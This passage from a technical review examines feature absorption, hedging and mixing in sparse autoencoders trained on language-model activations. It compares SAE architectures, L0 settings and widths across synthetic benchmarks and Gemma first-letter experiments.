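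The paper's formula for the second latent's direction appears to mistakenly swap $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ relative to the accompanying text. This does not affect the proof, which uses only the activations, and these follow the text's convention.

### A different threshold under the same name

The lemma has no threshold: under its assumptions, absorption always wins. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, do derive one, for an SAE that pays $\lambda$ per active latent, but they use "absorption" for a different outcome. In their model, several children such as "apple" and "pear" share a parent direction, and each adds a detail of its own with strength $\rho$. If $n$ children are present, the SAE can use $n$ child latents at a cost of $\lambda n$, or a single parent latent at a cost of $\lambda$ plus an error of $\rho^2 n$ for the lost details. The single latent is cheaper once

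$$\lambda \ge \frac{\rho^2 n}{n-1}$$

For two children with $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. Above it, the optimal SAE represents only "fruit" and drops the distinction between apples and pears.

Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as gaps in the parent latent, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe it as child latents disappearing. In the solution that Zhang and colleagues treat as free of absorption, every child latent carries the parent's direction and no separate parent latent fires. This closely resembles what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem does not predict the gaps that the earlier paper measured. Their threshold therefore can't be used to find an L0 at which a "starts with S" latent becomes reliable.

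### From the cheapest solution to a trained SAE

These proofs all compare the losses of different solutions, but training may not reach any of them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested a setting where theory predicts absorption. A proof from a research agenda by Lionel Levine shows that with two nested features, the best possible dictionary has one direction for the parent and one for the parent and child combined (the bottom row of the table). Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 artificial features packed into 64 dimensions, varying the share of features arranged in parent–child pairs.

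None of the 200 SAEs learned a combined direction of the predicted kind, even when every feature belonged to a pair, and none recovered all the true features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their density of active units was 10 to 28 times the true density, and most of their directions were far from any feature. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimiser across the full range of settings, also learned no combined directions, and none recovered all the true features.

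These results do not refute the proofs. The two-feature theorem concerns an ideal encoder, and Plascencia notes that the trained SAEs may still be close to the optimum of their own, different objective. Each nested child was also present in only about one sample in a thousand, compared with one in twenty in the four-feature experiment, so at the same penalty absorption could reduce the loss by only about a fiftieth as much. The derivations also assume that the SAE already represents all the other features correctly, which these SAEs did not. But the experiment shows that training may not produce the solution a proof identifies as optimal.

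Such proofs are even further from establishing how often absorption occurs in a language model. That rate depends on how many of the model's features form hierarchies, how often the child features appear, and how steady the relative strengths of parent and child are. Nobody can calculate it without a list of the model's true features, which doesn't exist.

The proofs also do not rank the architectures. An L1 penalty rewards even a slight weakening of the parent latent, but the reward is smaller when the child feature is weak or when feature strengths vary. A penalty on the number of active latents gives no reward until the parent stops firing completely, and then gives the full reward. The two penalties have different units, and setting two SAEs to the same L0 does not make their incentives equal, because the value of a freed TopK slot depends on which other features compete for it. An L1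 SAE could have many slightly weakened parent latents while a TopK SAE has fewer affected parents, each failing to fire at all on some inputs. Which SAE looks worse would depend on whether the test counts weak firing as a failure.

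## Synthetic data with known features

Researchers know all the true features when they generate the activations themselves. They choose a set of directions, decide how often each one is present, and add up the ones present in each sample. They train an SAE on these sums alone, then compare its latents with the chosen directions. The toy runs with four and twelve features used this method. Larger datasets show whether the same errors arise with thousands of features and a limited number of latents, and which architectures make them most often.

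Poor results on such data are more informative than good ones, because SAEs are designed for data of exactly this form. Language models may have features that are not linear directions, so good results on synthetic data prove little about language models.

### A benchmark with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard dataset of this kind, with 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees. Each tree has four levels, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be present only when its parent is, siblings never occur together, and a child tends to be stronger when its parent is stronger. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. Weak random correlations add further dependencies. Feature frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve, as word frequencies do, with base rates from 0.05% to 40% of samples.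 The data's true L0, the average number of features present per sample, is 34.

With 21 times as many features as dimensions, the directions have to overlap. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average feature has a similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

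The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, one for every four features, because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. An SAE this narrow should learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) makes the same assumption when it uses such SAEs to audit quality metrics. Those features would be the 2,688 in the top three levels of the trees and 1,408 of the 8,192 at the bottom. In the upper levels, a parent and its children can each have a latent, so absorption is possible. Most features at the bottom have no latent, although their parents do.

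The benchmark has two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' decoder directions match the true features. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs. The other score measures how accurately the latents fire. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction and averages the latents' F1 scores.

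Neither F1 nor MCC isolates absorption, but the two-latent example shows how absorption lowers both. If "short" completely absorbs "starts with S", the parent latent keeps the right decoder direction and loses only recall, the share of its feature's occurrences on which it fires. If children that absorb the parent feature are present in half of its occurrences, the parent latent's recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.67, even if it never fires wrongly. The child latent fires at exactly the right times, but its direction, $c + p$, has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $c$, which lowers MCC.

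### Five designs compared

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE (ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each. To make the comparison fair, a controller adjusted the sparsity penalties of the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs during training until they reached the target L0. The Matryoshka SAEs used the BatchTopK rule.

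Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both measures of latent quality, MCC and F1, but reconstructed the data poorly. Their scores dropped at the lowest L0 values, apparently because many latents had died. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly throughout and had nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but scored poorly on both MCC and F1. In a variant with deeper trees, the L1 SAEs did poorly on every measure.

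The highest F1 score of any SAE design was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features with a linear rule, but the SAEs, which are trained without labels, did not learn it.

In all these designs, raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct. At low L0, latents have to stay off in some cases where their feature is present. Raising L0 lets them fire in more of those cases, but also on weak evidence, including the small overlaps between unrelated features. Higher recall at high L0 is consistent with declining absorption, but firing on weaker evidence would also produce it.

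The Matching Pursuit result is a reason to be cautious about more powerful encoders. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time. At each of $k$ steps, it finds the decoder direction that best fits what remains of the activation vector, then subtracts the component along that direction. When features overlap, the remainder can resemble a feature that isn't present, and choosing that feature's latent still reduces the error.

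To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 1,536 and 256, since fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better because they used accidental overlaps to fit it, but their MCC and F1 scores fell. The other designs reconstructed the data less well.

Matryoshka SAEs generally still led on latent quality, and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction, when the researchers changed the correlations, frequencies and depth of the trees. But when feature strengths varied much more, every design's MCC rose and its F1 fell, and L1 SAEs had the best MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. Nobody knows how much feature strengths vary in language models, so the low rank of L1 SAEs on synthetic data may not carry over to them.

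### A second study with a different winner

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking, with plain TopK well ahead. *SynthSAEBench* had not tested plain TopK. The dataset in *Sanity Checks* has 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. The SAEs were set to match, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

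When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mainly the most frequent features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the difference in recovery was not visible in reconstruction quality.

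This dataset is harder than it looks because its features overlap heavily. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's overlap with its closest neighbour is well over 0.3 by the benchmark's measure, more than twice the value in *SynthSAEBench*. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting, with correlated features, would only be harder. Correlation does add difficulty, but realistic features would probably overlap less, which would make the task easier.

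They also trained the same four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data. Their recovery score is the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent.

| Design | Recovery, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 100 | Variance explained, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
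| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed relatively poorly in both studies, but their latents ranked first in one and last in the other. Neither paper explains this reversal, but several differences between the studies could contribute to it.

MCC matches each latent to at most one feature, so an SAE with 4,096 latents is scored on only 4,096 of the 16,384 features. It can score well if it represents the frequent, general features well. An average over all true features also includes those for which the SAE has no latent.

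The SAEs probably differed in width too, though *Sanity Checks* does not give the width for this run. If 4,096 latents each matched one feature perfectly, the remaining three quarters of the features would have chance overlaps of about 0.15, for an average of about 0.36. Sharing latents among several features could raise the average somewhat, but not to 0.825. Either the TopK SAE was wider, or the average was over latents instead of features.

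The first $k$ value is well below the true L0 of 34, and the second is about three times too high, yet every design scored better with the second. The recovery score doesn't account for when latents fire, so it doesn't penalise the false positives that a high L0 produces.

Differences in training may matter most. Korznikov and colleagues reused the hyperparameters from their smaller experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka SAEs an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. In the table, BatchTopK explained ten percentage points less variance than TopK at $k=20$, although it activates the same number of latents on average and can vary that number between inputs. A BatchTopK SAE with the TopK SAE's weights should reconstruct about as well, so training probably stopped at a poor solution.

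Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents per sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But Matching Pursuit has the same kind of limit, and its latents were poor. Korznikov and colleagues also call TopK's lead an artifact of the simplified setup, because it disappeared on language models, where SAEs with partly random weights did about as well on standard tests as fully trained ones. The synthetic results show that designs with similar reconstruction can differ greatly in the features they find, but they do not establish which architecture is best.

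### Feature hedging: too few latents

At the bottom of the *SynthSAEBench* trees, most parents have a latent but most children do not. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the simplest case of this, an SAE with one latent and data with two features. The parent, $p$, is present in 25% of samples. The child, $c$, is present in a fifth of those samples and in no others. The ideal latent would represent $p$ and ignore $c$.

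Reconstruction loss favours a different solution. Suppose the latent tilts slightly towards the child, so that it points along $p + \varepsilon c$, and uses the same direction to encode and decode. Its squared errors are

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ when only } p \text{ is present}, \qquad \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ when both are present}$$

For a small tilt, the first error grows with $\varepsilon^2$ while the second falls by about $2\varepsilon$, so some tilt always lowers the average loss. With these frequencies, the average loss is lowest at $\varepsilon \approx 0.24$, where it is 0.038, compared with 0.05 at no tilt. In the trained SAE, the latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, which is close to this optimum.

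A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the tilted latent fires no more often than the ideal one. For the same reason, this kind of hedging barely affects F1. The cosine similarity with $p$ is also still 0.97. The harm comes when many small components like this one accumulate in each latent.

Hedging also occurred without a hierarchy between the features. When the second feature could occur alone but was more common alongside the first, the latent again picked up part of it. A strong L1 penalty prevented this, because the mixed latent would also have fired on the second feature alone. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the second, and the penalty made no difference. In these two cases, the SAE learned both features correctly when it had a latent for each.

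Absorption and hedging thus respond to width in opposite ways. Absorption requires the child feature to have its own latent, which is more likely in a wider SAE, while hedging occurs only when the child has no latent. They also affect the weights differently. Hedging mixes part of the child feature into both the encoder and the decoder of the parent latent, whereas absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder correct.

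Chanin and colleagues used the decoder to look for hedging in language models. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same second set of tokens. If an old latent had represented part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. Their measure, hedging degree, is how much the old latents' decoder directions differ between the two SAEs along the directions of the new latents, minus the same difference along 64 random directions.

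On Gemma 2 2B, hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages mixing positively correlated features. A very low L0 increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but this effect was small compared with that of width.

In one example, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE of width 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on style sheets in web page code. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

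Matryoshka SAEs contain narrow dictionaries that have to reconstruct the input on their own, which reduces absorption but makes hedging worse. They still scored best on *SynthSAEBench*, so the reduced absorption seems to outweigh the added hedging, at least on that dataset.

### Mixed features: too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature but still be unable to activate enough of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 therefore has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns wrong features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and fidelity.

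Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of samples, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. A second SAE started from this correct solution but moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first. These components were negative when the correlations were negative, and did not appear when the features were uncorrelated. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

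The cause is again reconstruction loss. When a sample contains more features than the SAE can represent at once, a latent that fires can reduce the error by including part of a feature whose latent has to stay off. Training therefore favours the wrong directions. In a larger experiment, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0.

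This also undermines the usual way of comparing architectures, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0. A method that found exactly the right features would score worse than its competitors wherever L0 was too low. Some of the improvements in reconstruction in 2024 may have come from mixing features more effectively.

The paper proves that the correct solution is not even a local optimum for a TopK SAE whenever some samples contain more than $k$ features. Turning one latent slightly towards an excluded feature reduces the error in proportion to the turn, while the errors it adds elsewhere grow only with the square of the turn. This argument implies positive mixing between any two features that occur together, but the experiments did not find this for uncorrelated and negatively correlated features. The likely reason is that the proof leaves out biases. A trained SAE can add the average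 amount of a missing feature through its decoder bias, as the single-latent SAEs did in the hedging experiments. A latent can then reduce the error further only by predicting departures from that average, and the correlation determines the sign of those departures.

A numerical example in the proof connects this error to absorption. One feature occurs alone in 40% of samples and together with a second feature in another 40%, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. With the correct directions, the expected error is 0.4. Mixing some of the second feature into the first latent lowers it to about 0.15. But the second feature never occurs alone in this example, so it is a child of the first. If the SAE leaves the first latent unchanged and points the second along p + c, the sum of the parent and child directions, the error falls to zero, and the absorption is complete. When L0 is too low,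 the SAE therefore minimizes error by absorbing if the features are parent and child, and by mixing if they are merely correlated.

Too high an L0 also produces mixed latents, but some latents remain correct. In the experiment with 50 features, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many features correctly, while at an L0 of 5 every latent was wrong. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training ended with the correct features, while those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

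### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. Two latents that contain shares $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of one shared feature, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine similarity of $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. The proposed measure averages the absolute similarity over all pairs of the SAE's $h$ latents:

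$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

The method is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the dataset with 50 features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed near 11 when the features shared only 40 dimensions and so overlapped.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents detect labelled concepts, worked best near the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma, they estimated a correct L0 of about 200 to 250. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, and the range that Barez and colleagues describe as common is also below this estimate.

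The estimate is less precise than it looks. At layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ hardly changed over a wide range above 200, and its minimum lay within that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure alongside other tests, mainly to rule out values that are too low. The agreement with sparse probing gives the estimate some independent support, but the latent that best detects a concept can still miss cases that other latents have absorbed.

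The best L0 also depends on the SAE. In the 50-feature data, an SAE with 25 latents worked best at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are present on average. This may be why *SynthSAEBench* uses an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most designs, even though 34 features are present, since its SAEs have latents for only a quarter of all the features. Even at its best L0, the SAE with 25 latents mixed features that had no latent of their own into its latents.

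The architecture matters most when L0 is too high. On Gemma, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs behaved alike at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at sparse probing at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that having a separate threshold for each latent helps, since a single threshold can let some latents fire too often and others too rarely. Their BatchTopK SAEs seemed to show both problems at an L0 of 750. In the synthetic data, the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a variant whose penalty levels off for strong activations, so this may not hold for every JumpReLU SAE.

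### Whether a higher L0 cures absorption

For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, raising L0 to the right value removes one cause of absorption, the shortage of active latents. But if an SAE has already absorbed a parent feature, the loss doesn't then push it back to the clean solution. The runs that started with too low an L0 stayed wrong, which suggests that training should start with a high L0 and lower it. With an L1 penalty, as in the two-latent calculation, a higher L0 weakens the incentive to absorb but doesn't remove it.

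When L0 rises above the right value, latents miss fewer cases but produce more false positives, and in the synthetic data they begin to mix features again. That tradeoff might be acceptable for monitoring a rare, dangerous concept, but probably not for working out what a latent represents.

Changing L0 cannot remove hedging between a parent feature and a child feature that has no latent of its own, because the parent latent is already active whenever the child is present. Removing it requires more latents, which create more opportunities for absorption. L0 and width therefore have to change together, and even then the SAEs in these experiments performed well below the labelled classifiers.

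None of these studies directly counted cases of absorption as L0 increased, although synthetic data would make this easy. A study could record how often each parent latent is inactive when its feature is present, separately for samples with and without a child feature.

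## Absorption measured in language models

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they can measure absorption only for concepts they can check in some other way. Spelling is convenient because anyone can tell whether a word starts with S, and every word that does is a possible child feature.

### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues used single tokens of English letters, with or without a leading space. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name a first letter by giving it a few completed examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished line about a new word. The model named first letters well for tokens of every length, but it was worse at spelling longer tokens in full.

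The researchers recorded the residual stream at the word itself and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. Each probe gives a direction for its letter and shows how well a linear detector can identify that letter.

The prompt also allows a causal test. The researchers insert the SAE into the model, switch off one latent at the word's position, and see how strongly the model still favours the right letter. Their measure is

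$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_l$ is the model's raw score (logit) for letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter. They add the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE changes nothing by itself.

### Counting absorbed words

The absorption rate for a letter takes five steps to calculate:

1. Find the main latents, using the test for feature splitting described earlier. If adding one more latent to the classifier raises its F1 score by over 0.03, that latent counts as a main latent too. For the pair of "L" latents, the jump was about 0.08, and every later one was below 0.01.
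2. Collect the false negatives, which are the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200, they take a random sample of 200.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much $m$ would fall if each active latent were off. They use integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids running the model again for every latent.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
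5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The word "short" easily meets the criteria for absorption. In the Gemma Scope SAE from the earlier example, the "starts with S" latent (6510) does not activate on it. The "short" latent (1085) has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe and an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect is well below 0.5.

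The absorption rate does not include the control that made the case of "short" convincing, in which latent 1085 no longer had a significant effect once the probe's direction was removed from it. For most of the words counted, the evidence shows only that one latent has a large effect on naming the letter and contains some of the letter's direction. This is weaker than the evidence for "short", because the latent's effect could also come from its other components.

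Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that a range of values would work about as well: 0.01 to 0.05 for the jump in F1, between 0 and 0.05 for the cosine similarity, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the gap in effect.

They expect the rate to be an underestimate. If two latents share the letter's direction equally, neither has a clear lead, and the word does not count as absorption. It also does not count if a main latent fires even weakly. In the toy run where the parent's strength varied, the parent latent still fired at 0.22 when it should have fired at 1, so this method would have found no absorption there.

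The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which excludes the last eight of the model's 26 layers. Around layer 18, attention copies the first-letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. After that, switching off a latent at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, so the measured rate would be near zero even if absorption were common.

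### Sparsity and width in Gemma Scope

Chanin and colleagues applied the metric to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which all use JumpReLU. They found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher at low L0 and in the wider SAEs. It varied greatly between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers.

L0 also changed the kind of mistake the main latents made. They had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0, as on synthetic data. Nobody had checked whether absorption caused the misses on synthetic data. In Gemma, absorption caused at least some of them, according to the ablation test.

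No SAE matched the linear probes. The average F1 score peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers. The best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. The peaks in average F1 are well below the L0 of 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for layer 12 by other means, so a good L0 for detecting first letters may be too low for the SAE as a whole.

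In another experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true first letter and setting the latent for a random other letter to its usual strength. This worked best with the narrower SAEs, at an L0 of 75 to 150. The answer changed completely for some words but not at all for others. Absorption would explain the unchanged answers, since switching off the main latent has no effect if another latent carries the letter.

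The study provides little evidence about architectures other than JumpReLU. Its only other SAEs were L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of two small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. The L1 SAEs all had the same penalty coefficient, which gave L0 values of 25 to 50 on Qwen and 27 to 110 on Llama. Absorption occurred in all three groups, so it isn't unique to JumpReLU, but these results are not enough to rank the architectures.

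### The SAEBench version of the metric

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, wanted a metric that would work at every layer and detect partial absorption. They kept the first-letter task, the probes and the search for main latents, but replaced the ablation test with a calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction $u$:

$$M = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{main}} f_i\,(d_i \cdot u), \qquad A = \sum_{\substack{i\,\notin\,\text{main}\\ d_i\cdot u\,>\,0}} f_i\,(d_i \cdot u), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{A}{A+M}$$

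The score applies to words that the probe classifies correctly and for which $M$ is smaller than the original activation's component along $u$. Other correctly classified words score zero, and the SAE's result is the average over all correctly classified words.

In the toy run with partial absorption, the main latent supplies 0.22 of the parent's direction and the child latent supplies 0.78, so the score is 0.78. The original method would count no absorption here. This difference affects comparisons between architectures because the two-latent derivation suggested that an L1 penalty should produce many parent latents that fire too weakly, and the original method does not count those.

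The drawback is weaker evidence of causation, because a latent can point along the probe's direction without the model using that component. The formula also allows minimum thresholds on similarity and contribution, but the published settings effectively turn them off. Any active latent that happens to overlap slightly with the probe therefore adds to $A$, and overlaps in the opposite direction do not subtract from it.

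Papers also differ in whether lower or higher absorption numbers are better. A lower absorption rate or raw score is better, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* reports absorption this way. Karvonen and colleagues instead plot one minus the score, so that higher is better on all their graphs, and Zhu and colleagues do the same in their tables. An "absorption" of 0.76 in such a table means a raw score of 0.24. All scores below are raw scores.

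### Seven designs compared

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on the same data in the same order. They used seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640, on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Besides the designs described earlier, they included p-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and gradually makes it closer to a count of active latents.

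The paper plots the scores of individual designs without giving the numbers, but it describes how the designs rank. The table shows the results for the widest SAEs on Gemma, alongside a ranking of how well the designs preserve the model's predictions.

| Design | Rank on preserving predictions, L0 below 100 | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1 | Intermediate |
| TopK | 2 | Intermediate |
| JumpReLU | 3 | Intermediate |
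| Gated | 4 | Intermediate, more than p-annealing |
| Matryoshka | 5 | Least, at L0 of 40 to 200 |
| P-annealing | 6 | Intermediate, less than gated |
| ReLU | 7 | Most |

Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries are meant to preserve general latents, had the least absorption despite mediocre reconstruction, so better reconstruction did not mean less absorption. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30–40% advantage for hierarchical designs on absorption and a related test. *Learning Multi Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* also reports much less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in BatchTopK SAEs, which use the same sparsity rule.

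The intermediate designs have similar levels of absorption. Zhu and colleagues report results for two of them, TopK and JumpReLU, and for AbsTopK, their own variant that allows negative activations. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, absorption was 0.24 for TopK, 0.25 for JumpReLU and 0.27 for AbsTopK. At layer 14 the order reversed, with 0.32 for TopK, 0.31 for JumpReLU and 0.30 for AbsTopK. In four other combinations of model and layer, TopK and JumpReLU differed by at most 0.03, which is less than either changed between layers 12 and 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

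ReLU's last place is less certain than it looks. In the beta version of the benchmark, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released with a blog post, ReLU SAEs seemed to absorb unusually little. After the team improved the training method, ReLU SAEs absorbed the most. The team attributes the earlier result to a large share of dead latents. This is plausible because an SAE with many dead latents is in effect narrower, so it has fewer child latents that can absorb a parent feature.

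The scoring changed too. The beta version counted a word only if the main latents failed to detect it and another latent supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. The final version also counts words whose main latents fire too weakly, which should raise the scores of L1 designs in particular. L1 shrinkage could raise them further because it weakens every activation. A word scores above zero only when the main latents fall short of the original activation, and shrinkage will make this happen more often in a ReLU SAE. Some of ReLU's poor result may therefore reflect shrinkage instead of absorption.

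### Separating architecture from L0

Within a given architecture, raising L0 reduced absorption, so a TopK SAE with an L0 of 30 and a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 150 could differ in absorption mainly because of L0 rather than architecture. The true decline may be steeper than the measured one, because having more active latents should produce more chance overlaps with the probe, which raise the absorption score.

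At equal L0, Matryoshka SAEs do clearly better than the rest. ReLU SAEs also differ from the rest, though this gap partly depends on the scoring, and the other architectures differ little from each other. Above an L0 of 200, however, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs across the benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues warn against using their averages over the L0 range from 40 to 200 to compare architectures, because each design's SAEs are distributed differently within that range.

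The evidence is also narrow. Seven designs, three widths, six L0 values and two models make 252 combinations, so a suite of just over 200 SAEs probably includes few repeated runs with different seeds. The results on Pythia-160M followed substantially different patterns, which the team attributes to the small model's poorer handling of concepts such as spelling. The ranking in the table is therefore based on only one layer of one model.

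A high L0 is better for limiting absorption, but other uses of SAEs do not favour it. People often found latents easier to interpret at low L0, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

Width affected absorption more consistently than the choice among the intermediate designs did. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The trend continued in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. This fits the explanation that absorption requires a separate latent for the child feature, since wider SAEs have more latents for specific features.

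### Large SAEs that recover both parent and child

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) predict that general latents deteriorate and then recover as SAEs grow, so greater width would not always worsen absorption. Their theory assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features. They prove that an SAE with near-optimal reconstruction and the right L0 recovers the most frequent features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. A second theorem extends this result to families with one parent feature and two child features.

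Their example is a family of three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one latent available for this family learns a blend that fires on every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn all three features separately. A general latent could therefore disappear at medium widths and return at large ones.

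The theorem seems to contradict the proofs that absorption lowers the loss, but it rests on different assumptions. If the parent has strength $z_1$ and the child $z_2$, the same activation can be written in two ways:

$$z_1 p + z_2 c = (z_1 - \delta z_2)\,p + z_2\,(c + \delta p)$$

The right-hand side is partial absorption. It works only if $z_1 - \delta z_2$ is never negative, because activations cannot be negative. Peng and colleagues assume that the child is sometimes much stronger than its parent, so any $\delta$ above zero causes errors on some inputs. Their SAE also has no sparsity penalty and can activate as many latents as there are features present. Under these conditions, absorption reduces accuracy without any offsetting benefit. The earlier proofs assumed either an L1 penalty or too few active latents, both of which make absorption advantageous.

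If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features an SAE is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of its width. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than that.

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents. In most cases, principal component analysis, a standard method for finding directions without sparsity, gave almost no overlap.

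The parent and child categories came from three hierarchies with known labels: the first letter and first two letters of 200,000 English words, the continents and countries of about 69,000 cities, and the biological classification of about 123,000 species. For each category, the best latent and activation threshold were chosen on one half of the data, and F1 was measured on the other. Average F1 was highest at one of the two largest autoencoder widths for every level of every hierarchy.

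The predicted disappearance and return occurred for the letter A. For one of the embedding models, the table groups words by their first two letters and gives the share of each group on which the main "a" latent fired.

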